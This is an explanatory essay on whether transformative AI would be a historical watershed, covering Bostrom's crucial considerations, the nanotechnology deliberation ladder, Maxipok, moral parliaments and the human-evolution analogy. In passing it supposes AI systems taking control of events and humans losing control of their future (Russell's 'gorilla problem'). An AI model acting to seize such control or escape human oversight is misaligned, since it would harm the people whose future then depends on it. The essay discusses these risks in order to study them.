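# Crucial considerations about the long-run future, and whether transformative AI would be a historical watershed

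## What the long-run future and a historical watershed mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would vastly outperform the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain, including strategy, science and invention. People who study humanity's long-run future disagree about what to compare its arrival with. Some compare it to the industrial revolution, which hugely changed what people could make and do. Others compare it to the emergence of human intelligence, after which a single species came to dominate the planet. Still others accept neither comparison, because they expect AI to be one important technology among many or doubt that the present transition will matter much on the longest timescales.

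Whether transformative AI would be a historical watershed affects what we should do now. The answer may even be a "crucial consideration", one that would overturn a plan rather than merely adjust it. A watershed is a transition after which history runs differently, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as "differently".

### Long-run outcomes and their value

A long-run outcome is how things go for Earth-originating life over thousands to billions of years, including whether it survives. *The Future of Humanity*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), gives examples of what matters at this scale: whether and when Earth-originating life dies out, whether it colonises the galaxy, whether machine intelligence surpasses biological intelligence, and whether the quality of life radically improves or deteriorates. An election or a recession matters at this scale only if it changes something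 of this kind.

Bostrom points out that the distant future can be easier to predict than the near future. For example, we might not know where a traveller will be one hour into her journey, but still know that she will have arrived after five hours.

To compare actions whose results are uncertain, writers in this field use expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability (EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ). Suppose, for illustration, that humanity faces a 10 per cent chance of extinction, that a research programme would cut this to 9.9 per cent, and that survival has the value V while extinction has the value zero. The programme then adds 0.001 × V, which is ten million lives if V is ten billion lives, and a billion if V is a trillion. A large enough V can therefore outweigh everything else in the calculation. But the gain also depends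 on the change in probability, and if nobody can change the probabilities, the gain is zero however large V is.

An existential risk is a risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of the potential for a good future. On Bostrom's account, however, *Homo sapiens* could disappear without an existential disaster if new forms of intelligent life had by then carried on and expanded what people valued. A sufficiently horrible global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential disaster even if the species survived. He thinks an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States would probably cause neither human extinction nor an existential disaster, because the survivors could rebuild.

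Bostrom collected several estimates of how likely such a disaster is. The Canadian philosopher John Leslie put the chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries at 30 per cent, and Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave it no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first. These are personal judgments, and Leslie's rests partly on the "Doomsday argument", a disputed piece of probabilistic reasoning. Bostrom also concedes that scholars who see grave danger are more likely to write books about it.

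### Four families of futures

Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four types. In extinction, the species dies out and leaves no meaningful successor. In recurrent collapse, advanced civilisation falls, recovers and falls again without end. In a plateau, technological capability levels off at or somewhat above where it is now and stays there. In posthumanity, the human condition changes radically.

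By a posthuman condition he means one that has at least one of these features: a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, a large share of people with cognitive capacities more than two standard deviations above today's human maximum, near-complete control over sensory input for most people most of the time, psychological suffering as a rare event, or any change of comparable depth. He admits that the list is vague and arbitrary. Life in a posthuman condition would not necessarily be good. His diagrams plot technological development, and he warns that a higher point on them is not necessarily better.

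He regards recurrent collapse and the plateau as the less likely kinds of scenario. An endless cycle of collapse would need a cause strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation, whatever precautions it takes, but never strong enough to kill the species. A plateau would need technological progress to stop. Physical law does not appear to require that, and technical difficulty would only slow progress unless it blocked every route, from biotechnology to AI. If people decided to stop, the decision would have to bind every country and underground movement for tens of thousands of years, and the surveillance or mind control needed to enforce it might itself amount to a posthuman condition.

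If this reasoning holds, the likely outcomes in the very long run narrow to extinction or some form of posthumanity, and the main concern becomes the transition from the present condition to the next one. But the reasoning depends heavily on how long the horizon is, because a plateau of a few thousand years is much easier to imagine than a permanent one.

### The transitions so far

Three past transitions supply the comparisons: the emergence of the human species, the start of farming and the industrial revolution.

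Recent fossil evidence has pushed the presence of *Homo sapiens* in Africa back to more than 300,000 years ago, according to Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues (2026) in *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage*. The key fossils come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, and anthropologists have argued over them for decades. *Pan‐Africanism vs. single‐origin of Homo sapiens* (2022) lists past interpretations ranging from an African Neanderthal about 40,000 years old to an early member of our own species. The faces look modern, but *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa* (2018) describes the braincases as elongated, unlike the globular braincases of living people. This suggests that the shape of the brain, and possibly its function, continued to evolve within the species. Other early fossils are about 260,000, 195,000 and 160,000 years old. The emergence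 of human intelligence therefore has no single date, and 300,000 years ago is a conventional starting point for a long process.

Farming began much later and in many places. *Let's go fishing* (2021), a study of how small-scale societies feed themselves, counts at least eleven regions of the world as independent centres of domestication and dates the earliest cereals with a recognisably domestic form to between 12,000 and 11,000 years ago. According to *Between domestication and civilization* (2019), cereals took some 2,000 to 3,000 years to become fully domestic, a process that ended around 7500–7000 BC in Western Asia and around 4500–4000 BC in China. Farming is called a revolution because of its effect on human life, but the change was too slow for anyone living through it to notice.

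*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) follows convention in placing the industrial revolution in Britain from the mid-eighteenth to the mid-nineteenth century. The paper uses the term to include both steam and coal and the shift to self-sustaining economic growth that followed.

Bostrom shows how these events are spaced by compressing the Earth's history into a single year. On that scale, *Homo sapiens* appeared less than 12 minutes ago, agriculture began a little over one minute ago, and the industrial revolution took place less than two seconds ago. His figure for *Homo sapiens* assumes that the species is 100,000 years old. The usual estimate is now 300,000 years, which changes the figure to about 35 minutes and means that people lived without farms for roughly 96 per cent of their time on Earth. By Bostrom's figures, the human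 population grew from about 5 million people 10,000 years ago to 200 million by the year 1, one billion by 1835 and 6.6 billion when he wrote.

### Three tests of a watershed

People who call a transition a turning point in history may mean any of three things, each with its own test. The capacity test is how much the transition changes what can be done. The direction test is who or what steers events afterwards. The dependence test is how much the very long-run outcome depends on how the transition goes.

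Farming easily passes the capacity test, since it took people from small foraging bands to settled civilisations and multiplied their numbers. It fails the direction test because, although power shifted towards those who held land and grain, human beings steered events both before and after. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, observes that applied human intelligence seems to have produced the technologies and ideas behind both the agricultural and the industrial revolutions. However, Bostrom (2007), in *Technological revolutions*, notes that such upheavals reshape culture and perhaps human nature, so the people in charge afterwards may not be quite the same sort of people.

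The archaeology suggests that the arrival of farming did not depend on any one place. *Unravelling domestication* (2025) describes how people in very different cultures and landscapes, from tropical forests to arid deserts and high mountains, developed farming and herding independently. This is good evidence that farming would have arisen even if the foragers of the Fertile Crescent had never sown a field. It is much weaker evidence that the way farming began had no lasting effect, since early farming societies may have passed on political habits and beliefs that would not have developed if farming had begun differently.

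Industrialisation passes the capacity test most clearly. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot average world output and war-making capacity over about four thousand years, and both lines turn sharply upwards at the industrial revolution, even on a logarithmic scale. Industrialisation fails the direction test for the same reason as farming. The evidence on dependence is thin because industrialisation began once and then spread, so there is no independent second case to compare. Bostrom allows that if history were re-run, it might have come at another time and place, or inventions might have arrived in a slow trickle instead.

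Bostrom also offers a reason to think that the difference might not last. His "Technological Completion Conjecture" holds that if research never effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares this to pouring sand into a large box. Where one pours determines where the first heaps form, but the whole box fills in the end. If that is right, a world without Manchester's mills would still have reached industrial power some other way. However, the conjecture covers only the capabilities people obtain. Bostrom says that how they use them may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on laws and institutions, on individual choices and on chance.

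The emergence of human intelligence has the opposite profile. It passes the direction test because afterwards a species capable of long-range planning steered much of what happened on Earth. But through most of human history its effect on capacity looked small, because technology developed too slowly for anyone to notice.

A transition can be irreversible without the long-run future depending on how it goes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a change practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources it had. Electricity qualifies, because removing it now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. But the world would probably have ended up electrified whichever city had laid the first cables. The long-run future depends on a transition only if the transition could go in more than one way and the difference lasts, whether through extinction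 or through lock-in, a state of the world that becomes very hard to change. Bostrom means this kind of dependence when he writes that the actions of superintelligent machines could determine the future of humanity, "and whether there will be one".

### How transformative is "transformative AI"?

The most widely used yardstick for AI is a test of capacity. Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as momentous as the rise of farming or of industry. Because this leaves so much to judgment, he added a second, more detailed definition that any one of three developments would satisfy:

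- AI systems able to do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition;
- AI systems able to perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of total world wages;
- an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

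None of these definitions requires consciousness, or even general ability. A system could qualify by speeding up a few crucial sciences while remaining worse than people at many other things, so transformative AI is a broader category than superintelligence. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) attributes to Karnofsky a definition in which the transition happens "over a much shorter time period", but his own definitions don't specify a speed.

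Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who encounter the definition of transformative AI misunderstand it. Loose talk of multiple industrial revolutions does not help. An International Monetary Fund article (2025) suggests that the world may be living through a fourth industrial revolution because AI is probably a general purpose technology, meaning one with uses across many fields. Electricity was also a general purpose technology, but it did not remake civilisation as farming did. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Ben Garfinkel (2023) argues that general purpose technologies typically bring broad changes that unfold very gradually, and that the Neolithic and industrial revolutions become AI's closest analogues only if it ultimately replaces human labour in most domains.

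Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone turn this distinction into a scale with three levels. All three involve practically irreversible change, but they differ in how broad and extreme it is.

| Level | Kind of change | Past comparison | What might bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Mainly within one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons and their effect on warfare | Wider use of existing AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons |
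| Transformative AI | Broad enough to touch most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Practical language interfaces, or AI that learns from stored data to automate decisions |
| Radically transformative AI | Also extreme enough to shift measures of human progress and well-being radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together perform most economically relevant tasks |

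The labels can be confusing because what Karnofsky calls transformative AI matches the top level here, not the middle one. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI could have radical effects without milder ones coming first as a warning. They also point out that no single technology has clearly produced a top-level change alone; clusters of technologies did. AI might be an exception of a sort, because it is an underlying method that can produce a whole cluster.

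The top level of their scale covers changes like the rise of farming and industry, and there is no higher level for a change like the emergence of human intelligence. The scale also grades changes by breadth and size, without accounting for who is in charge. Its top level could therefore include both a world in which people used AI to become fifty times richer and a world in which AI systems had taken control of events.

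## Crucial considerations: arguments that can reverse a plan

A richer world and a world run by AI systems call for very different preparations. Someone who expects the first might work on sharing out the gains. If she came to expect the second, she might drop that work and pursue a different goal. Bostrom calls an argument that forces this kind of change a "crucial consideration."

Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Technological revolutions*, according to the EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Crucial consideration*. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. In *Technological revolutions*, Bostrom worried that some argument nobody had yet thought of might show that even our most careful attempts to improve the world were making it worse. He gave his fullest account of the idea in *Crucial Considerations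 and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in Oxford in July 2014.

### The hiker's compass

The talk begins with a hiker crossing a forest with a map and a compass. She takes careful readings to stay on course, and works out how much water she can pour away to lighten her load without running dry. These ordinary considerations help her reach her goal a little faster. Then she notices that the compass's magnet has come loose, so the needle could be pointing anywhere and her readings are worthless.

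The loose magnet removes her reasons for walking the way she was walking, but she still doesn't know which way north is. Other crucial considerations also give a reason to do the opposite of what one had planned.

Bostrom informally defines a crucial consideration as one that would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts if we took it into account. It calls for a major change of direction or priority, while an ordinary consideration calls for a minor correction. He also gives a definition for utilitarians, who hold that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. For them, a crucial consideration "radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal". It changes how well a broad aim, such as preventing pandemics or speeding up economic growth, promotes wellbeing, but wellbeing remains the standard of value. The informal definition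 is still necessary because an argument might overturn utilitarianism itself.

An argument can meet one definition but not the other. If one goal has an expected value of 5,000 and the next best has 100, an argument that cuts the first to 500 changes its value radically but leaves it the best goal. An argument's importance for a plan depends on whether it changes which goal is best, and on how much better the new best goal is than the old one.

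Bostrom also describes crucial consideration components, which are arguments, ideas or pieces of data that don't change anything by themselves but have a good chance of becoming central to a crucial consideration later. For example, the fact that there are vastly more insects than people has no practical consequence on its own. But if insects turned out to be sentient, the effects of our policies on insects might outweigh the effects on humans.

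### The nanotechnology ladder

A deliberation ladder is a sequence of crucial considerations about the same goal that point in alternating directions. Bostrom gives the example of voting. One reason to vote is to help put the better candidate in office. But a single vote almost never decides an election, which is a reason to stay at home. But the result affects millions of lives, so even a chance of one in several million of deciding it makes the trip worthwhile. Bostrom continues for ten steps, through overconfidence, the value of your time and what your friends will think of you, and stops only because he has run out of energy to continue.

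His more serious example is about whether to fund research into nanotechnology, here meaning the ability to build things with atomic precision. Nobody has this ability yet, and some researchers doubt that anyone ever will. Parts of the argument come from *Engines of Creation*, a book by the engineer Eric Drexler. It goes as follows:

1. We should fund nanotechnology, because it could lead to better medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
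2. We should not fund it, because armies and terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction, and these might threaten humanity's survival.
3. We should fund it after all. If the technology is possible, somebody will almost certainly develop it. If responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will get there first, which is more dangerous.
4. We should not add funding, because the responsible countries are already ahead. More money would not change who gets there first. It would only bring the technology sooner and leave less time to prepare.
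5. We should push as hard as we can. Hardly anyone is preparing for the dangers, and people will begin in earnest only when a huge project is under way. A project that starts earlier has further to go and takes longer, so it allows more years of serious preparation.
6. We should oppose extra funding. Superintelligence or universal surveillance might remove the dangers of nanotechnology if it came first, but nanotechnology would not remove the dangers of either. It is therefore better to face those dangers first.
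7. We should not oppose funding. Doing so would make enemies of the scientists in the field, and a small group can hardly change national budgets anyway. It would do better to befriend the scientists and encourage them to add safeguards.

The fifth step is the hardest to follow because it involves starting sooner to gain more time to prepare. Suppose a nanotechnology project would take 30 years if launched today but only 15 if launched 20 years from now, because other science would have advanced by then. The early project would finish in year 30 and the late one in year 35. But if people prepare only while a project is running, they would have 30 years to prepare in the first case and 15 in the second.

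Most of the steps keep the earlier argument and add a consideration it left out. The fourth step keeps the premise that responsible developers should get there first, and adds that they are already winning. The fifth keeps the premise that preparation time matters, but attributes that time to a different source. The sixth brings in other technologies and relies on Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture, under which we can choose only the order in which they arrive. The verdict flips each time because the missing consideration outweighs the whole earlier argument. The seventh step instead changes the question from what would be good for the world to what a small group can achieve.

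Some steps are weaker than others. Anyone who thinks people can prepare properly before a large project exists can reject the fifth step and return to the fourth. There is also no obvious reason to think the seventh step is the last, and Bostrom's slides include an eighth that he left blank.

### Why reversals are so common

People who want a healthy family, a successful career and some time to relax rarely face arguments like these. Bostrom thinks deliberation ladders are especially likely to trouble people who try to be thorough utilitarians, and he offers four possible reasons.

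The first is experience. Billions of people have pursued ordinary human goals and learned from the results, and evolution has probably shaped our preferences to fit opportunities we can use. Nobody has experience influencing advanced civilisations billions of years from now, but most of what a utilitarian cares about may lie in that distant future.

Trying to count every effect can make even everyday choices difficult. In an example from the EA Forum, a woman becomes a vegan because of how factory farms treat animals. She then learns of the "logic of the larder", the argument that eating animal products is acceptable because demand for them causes more animals to exist. Later she decides that farm animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness, so it is better if fewer of them exist, and she becomes a vegan again. Although she chooses what to eat every day, she has no experience of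 judging the total effect of those choices on all animals.

Bostrom's second reason is that the utilitarian goal is itself hard to understand. For example, the universe might be infinite. If it already contains an infinite amount of happiness, it is unclear how anyone could increase the total, or what it would mean to try.

Third, we may be fairly close to a pivot point in history, though others doubt this. Bostrom suggests that superintelligence might be that point. We would then be close enough to begin to see what will shape the future, but too far away to see what we should do about it. This would matter less to people with ordinary goals, since they probably don't value living for a billion years a million times more than living for a hundred.

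Finally, people may have only recently discovered the concepts needed to think about these questions, and may still be finding out what follows from them.

If reversals come mainly from new concepts, they should become rarer as people work through the implications. If they come from a lack of experience, we have no reason to expect them to stop, because nobody will get feedback on the very long run in time to use it. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* suggests a rough test. If new discoveries require ever smaller corrections, we have learned something about how much is left to find, while continued large swings suggest more searching is worthwhile. But corrections could also get smaller because everyone is looking in the same place.

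### Rules of thumb and signposts

Nobody can calculate all the effects of an action over billions of years, so Bostrom looks for something easier to calculate. He compares the problem to chess. A perfect player would follow every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game, but there are far too many. A chess program therefore looks perhaps a dozen moves ahead and then uses an evaluation function, which is a simple formula for estimating how good a position is:

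Evaluation = (c₁ × material) + (c₂ × mobility) + (c₃ × king safety) + (c₄ × centre control) + …

The weights c₁, c₂ and so on reflect how much each feature matters, and come from the experience of chess masters or from machine learning. Economists do something similar when they judge policies by a weighted sum of gross domestic product (GDP), employment, equality and the state of the environment. This sum is a useful approximation of goodness because economists can measure its parts and have some reason to think those parts are good, though they need not equate the sum with goodness.

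For utilitarians, Bostrom proposes the Maxipok rule, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK" outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule follows from his view that the likely long-run outcomes are extinction and posthumanity, because if he is right, which one happens matters far more than when it happens.

He presents Maxipok as a rule of thumb and gives cases in which it would fail. Suppose a policy cut the total risk of existential catastrophe from 10 to 9 per cent but created a 1 per cent risk of a future of endless torment. Someone following Maxipok would choose the policy, although it might be much worse than doing nothing. The rule also gives no weight to changes that make the future somewhat better or worse without causing or preventing a catastrophe.

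"Minimise existential risk" is still too general to act on. Bostrom breaks it down into wisdom, coordination and the order in which technologies arrive. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which would be stable on the launch pad or in space but cannot hover for long. The best future would need advanced technology and a great deal of wisdom and cooperation, but it may be important to have more wisdom and cooperation before certain technologies arrive.

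He then looks for signposts, which are things we could want more or less of. A useful signpost is a compromise between two requirements. It has to be visible from afar, so that we can tell whether an action brings us closer to it, and we have to be confident of its sign, meaning whether more of it is good or bad. "Maximise expected value" has the right sign, but it doesn't help us choose between actions. "Maximise the number of people in this room" is easy to act on, but we have no idea whether it would be good.

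These are some of the guesses that Bostrom made in 2014, all of which he described as very tentative:

| Possible signpost | Does he want more of it, or faster progress? | His reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | No | Faster computers would bring AI sooner and allow people with less understanding to build it |
| The lead of the front-running AI project | Yes | A project with a lead of many years could slow down to add safety measures |
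| Solutions to the problem of controlling AI | Yes | They would reduce the risks from machine intelligence |
| International peace and cooperation | Yes | People would be less likely to use powerful technology in war |
| Synthetic biology | Probably not | It may create existential risks, though it might also help to improve human thinking |
| Economic growth | Unclear | People who have thought hard about it disagree |
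| Preventing small and medium-sized catastrophes | Unclear | Surviving one might lead people to build better safeguards |

Economic growth comes first in the policy formula but has no clear sign in the table. Once the goal changes from good policy to avoiding existential catastrophe, this familiar measure of progress becomes useless as a guide. Bostrom also gives a more everyday example, in which a secretary in Oxford's computer science department sets up a mailing list that saves everyone time at almost no cost. If the list's main long-run effect is to bring dangerous AI slightly closer, she may have made the world worse in expectation.

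The example shows how fragile the method is. A chess program's weights have been tested in millions of games, but nobody has ever tested a signpost against the final outcome. A new argument could show that a signpost points the wrong way, or that Maxipok itself was the wrong rule.

### Acting when unknown arguments remain

Bostrom says he has no crisp answer to what we should do when there may be crucial considerations that nobody has discovered. He suggests several partial remedies, including avoiding hasty action, particularly action we can't undo, and working harder to find the missing arguments. This is sensible, but waiting can also be impossible to undo if the chance to act disappears.

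He also recommends changing our estimates by less than a new argument seems to require, because if crucial considerations keep turning up, another may soon weaken or reverse the latest one. His slides refer to "quiescence search", a technique that prevents chess programs from stopping their calculations at a misleading moment. A program that stops just after its queen takes a pawn will count the move as winning a pawn, even if the opponent is about to take the queen. Someone who has just heard a striking argument may also be judging too early. But a person who discounted every new argument completely would never correct a mistake.

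For uncertainty about morality itself, Bostrom proposes a different remedy, the parliamentary model. You give each moral theory delegates in proportion to how likely you think it is to be true, imagine the delegates bargaining, and do what they would decide. Bostrom (2009) first presented the model as a kind of metaphor and did not think it was exactly correct.

Newberry and Ord (2021) illustrate the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that only human welfare matters, in which case she should have the pie, because she would enjoy it most. She gives 30 per cent to a view that also counts animals such as pigs but not clams, 10 per cent to a view that counts all animals, and 20 per cent to a rule against ever eating pork. If she followed the most likely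 theory, she would order the pie, even though she thinks this is probably wrong. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order the linguine, which has a 50 per cent chance. Her parliament would probably settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it, while each of the other dishes faces strong objections.

To encourage compromise, Newberry and Ord have the delegates vote as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes. Even a large party then has a reason to bargain with a small one. But the option with the most votes wins, so Kira does not end up with a choice that almost all the delegates oppose. A very unlikely theory also cannot take over just because it implies enormous stakes, since the number of delegates depends only on probability.

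A parliament with three equal parties might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Treating many decisions together reduces the harm from such cycles, but a parliament that had to consider every choice in a person's life would be impossible to use. The rules of negotiation also need to be specified, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) approach this task using bargaining theory in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

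A moral parliament would not resolve the nanotechnology ladder, whatever its rules, because it is designed for disagreements about values, and the seven steps differ in their predictions about what would happen. Utilitarian delegates would be as unsure how to vote as any individual utilitarian. In this situation, Bostrom advises giving more weight to near-term and convenient goals. For example, someone who is partly selfish and partly altruistic might act on their selfish goals until they reach a stable conclusion about how to pursue their altruistic ones.

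### Does building capacity escape the problem?

Bostrom's last suggestion is to improve civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely about these questions. By this he mainly means making us more inclined to use power well, rather than giving us more of it. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group summary of the final chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, mentions some practical ways to do this, such as building a network of well-informed donors who take the future seriously and can respond to new arguments.

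This approach is attractive because it should help whatever the next argument turns out to be, in the way that learning to navigate by the sun would help the hiker whichever direction turns out to be right. But Bostrom accepts that another crucial consideration could show that building capacity was a mistake, and candidates are easy to think of. Better deliberation needs skilled people, money and efficient institutions, all of which could also speed up dangerous technologies, just as the secretary's mailing list might. If a pivot point is close, the new capacity may arrive too late to help. And wiser procedures may do harm if the people who control them have bad aims.

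A commenter on *Superintelligence 29* questions the preference for projects that look good under many different assumptions. If another project has a higher expected value, choosing the safer-looking one may just be ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds that is usually undesirable. The commenter suggests that the preference might be defensible if people systematically overestimate the benefits of their projects and underestimate the harms. Deliberation ladders give this defence some support, because someone at almost any step would have been too confident in their current plan. Building capacity is therefore reasonable for people who can't tell which direction is right, as long as they have enough time to use it.

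### Why the watershed claim is a crucial consideration

An invented example shows how much can depend on whether AI will be a watershed. A donor has enough money for one of two programmes. Programme A treats a common disease and yields 1,000 units of value whatever happens with AI. Programme B tries to make an AI watershed go well. If there is a watershed this century, 10 billion units depend on how it goes, and B raises the chance of a good result by one in a million. If there is no watershed, B achieves nothing. Where p is the chance of a watershed this century:

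Expected value of B = p × 0.000001 × 10,000,000,000 = p × 10,000

The two programmes tie when p is 0.1. If p is 0.01, B is worth 100 units and A is ten times better. If p is 0.5, B is worth 5,000 units and is five times better than A. An argument that moved the donor's estimate of p from 0.01 to 0.5 would be a crucial consideration, because she should then abandon A, even though nothing about the disease or the treatment has changed. An argument that moved her estimate from 0.2 to 0.9 would more than quadruple the value of B without changing her decision.

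Bostrom's advice about smaller updates matters here because the donor's choice can depend on how far she trusts a new argument. Suppose she starts with p at 0.05, and a new argument seems to show that it should be 0.2. If she accepts the argument in full, B is worth 2,000 units. If she moves only halfway, to 0.125, B is worth 1,250 and she should still choose it. But if she moves a quarter of the way, to 0.0875, B is worth 875 and she should stay with A.

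The example also shows how to value further research. Effective Altruism Concepts' *The importance of crucial considerations* justifies the search for such arguments by the value of information, which is how much better we can expect to choose once we know more. Suppose the donor's estimate is 0.08, so she would choose A, and a study is equally likely to move her estimate to 0.02 or 0.14. At 0.02 she would stay with A and get 1,000 units. At 0.14 she would switch to B and get 1,400. The average is 1,200, so the study is worth up to 200 units to her before she knows its result.

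The kind of watershed matters as well as its probability. Only a transition that passes the dependence test counts towards p, so AI could change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did without adding to p. The assumption that B raises the chance of a good result is just as important. If B accidentally lowered that chance, it would do more harm the more likely a watershed was.

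## The view that superintelligence would matter as much as the emergence of human intelligence

People who think an AI watershed is likely often draw an analogy with the emergence of human intelligence. In *Superintelligence*, a short answer to the online magazine Edge's question "What will change everything?", Bostrom (2009) wrote that humans owe their dominant position to their ingenious brains, since their muscles and teeth are unexceptional. If better brains made that much difference, machines that think better than people might make a similar one.

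### The argument in four steps

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans dominate the Earth because of their cognitive abilities.
2. Fairly small biological changes produced those abilities.
3. Machines could exceed human cognitive abilities by at least as much as humans exceed those of other apes.
4. The arrival of such machines could therefore affect the world as much as the arrival of humans did, or more.

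The argument uses "cognitive abilities" in a broad sense. Bostrom includes creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as book-learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, made a similar point in a 2008 book chapter. Guns also came from human minds, which weakens the objection that intelligence is no match for a gun. Some researchers agree that humans dominate the Earth but attribute this more to culture, the knowledge that groups build up over generations, than to individual brains.

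The premise about small changes comes from the opening of a later book with the same title, *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014), which attributes our much greater mental powers to "relatively minor changes" in the size and organisation of the brain. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. If such a modest difference explains why humans build cities and chimpanzees don't, another modest difference might matter just as much. But those changes may have carried our ancestors over a threshold that a species can cross only once, such as the ability to use language, and further increases in intelligence might then bring smaller benefits.

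The third premise is about what machines could do and doesn't include a date. In 2009 Bostrom thought human-level AI did not seem imminent and might take decades or centuries. He expected machines to go beyond that level because biology limits brains in ways that need not limit computers. For example, the size of a human brain is limited because a baby's skull has to fit through the birth canal, but a data centre can fill a warehouse.

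In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, raises a related worry about whether humans could keep control of their own future in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. He calls this the "gorilla problem". Millions of years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise, by accident, to the human lineage. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide.

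Most people wish gorillas no harm, but gorillas have suffered largely because people wanted their land or meat. The example shows how a more capable species can do great damage without hostility. It is a weaker guide to whether humans would lose control, because the people who build AI can design it, test it and decide whether to release it, which the gorillas' ancestors could not do with humans.

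### How much changed when humans arrived

Biomass, the total weight of living things, gives a rough measure of how much humans changed the world. According to Our World in Data, land mammals 100,000 years ago weighed about 120 million tonnes in total, and essentially all were wild. The biomass of wild mammals has since fallen by roughly 85 per cent, but the total biomass of mammals has grown greatly because people and their livestock have multiplied.

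The change has been fastest in the past two centuries. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimate in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and domesticated mammals combined. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The Weizmann Institute of Science, where Greenspoon works, estimates that wild mammals, including sea mammals, now weigh 60 million tonnes. Wild mammals' share of all mammal biomass has fallen from about a half to about a twentieth.

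Figures for the distant past are much less certain. In 2018 Bar-On and colleagues estimated that the total biomass of large land mammals, including humans and livestock, had risen roughly fourfold since before the great extinctions of the last ice age, from about 0.04 to 0.17 billion tonnes of carbon. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes media reports and campaigners for largely ignoring the uncertainty in the older figure, which Bar-On and colleagues had warned about.

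Researchers also disagree about how much wild mammals weigh in total today. Santini and colleagues proposed a method based on local population densities, which gives 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) call the population sizes behind such totals unreasonably high. But even 55 million tonnes is only a twentieth of the weight of humans and their domesticated mammals, so the dispute hardly affects the comparison.

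The pattern is similar for movement. Milo (2025) and co-workers multiplied the weight of animals by the distance they travel, and found that humans, with their vehicles, account for about 40 times as much movement as all wild birds, land arthropods and wild land mammals combined. Human walking alone accounts for six times as much. The full paper, *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, gives an uncertainty of about threefold for wild land animals and 1.3-fold for humans. If the animal figure were too low and the human figure too high by those factors, humans would still account for about ten times as much movement.

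These measures show how far one species has redirected the planet's resources, but a species' total weight doesn't measure its power, since domesticated cattle have multiplied enormously and control nothing. The timing also complicates the argument. The total weight of wild land mammals fell only from 120 to 90 million tonnes between 100,000 and 10,000 years ago, when people already had large brains, and the most dramatic changes came after farming began. Defenders of the view can answer that those brains made farming possible. Even so, the first great jump in intelligence took a very long time to show its full effects.

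### A place among the major evolutionary transitions

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale stops at changes like farming and industry, but evolutionary biologists use a longer scale that includes the emergence of human society.

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight major transitions in evolution, including the origin of chromosomes, complex cells and animal colonies. They defined these events mainly as changes in how life stores and transmits information, according to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. The eighth was the shift from primate societies to human societies, which language made possible. Parents could pass on what they had learned as well as their genes, and a good idea could spread within a lifetime. *Disentangling the schema turn* (2025) adds that each transition changed how life evolves as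 well as life itself.

Language may stand out even among major evolutionary transitions. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) reports Kun's argument that only the genetic code and human language count both as major transitions and as new "codes of life".

However, Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also noticed that after many transitions, things that once reproduced independently could reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. For example, the bacterium that became part of the complex cell can no longer reproduce on its own. Language doesn't fit this pattern, because people who talk to each other still have children of their own. Many biologists have since centred the theory on the formation of new, higher-level individuals. Paul Rainey's 2023 paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, distinguishes transitions that only change how information travels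 from those that also create a new unit for natural selection to act on.

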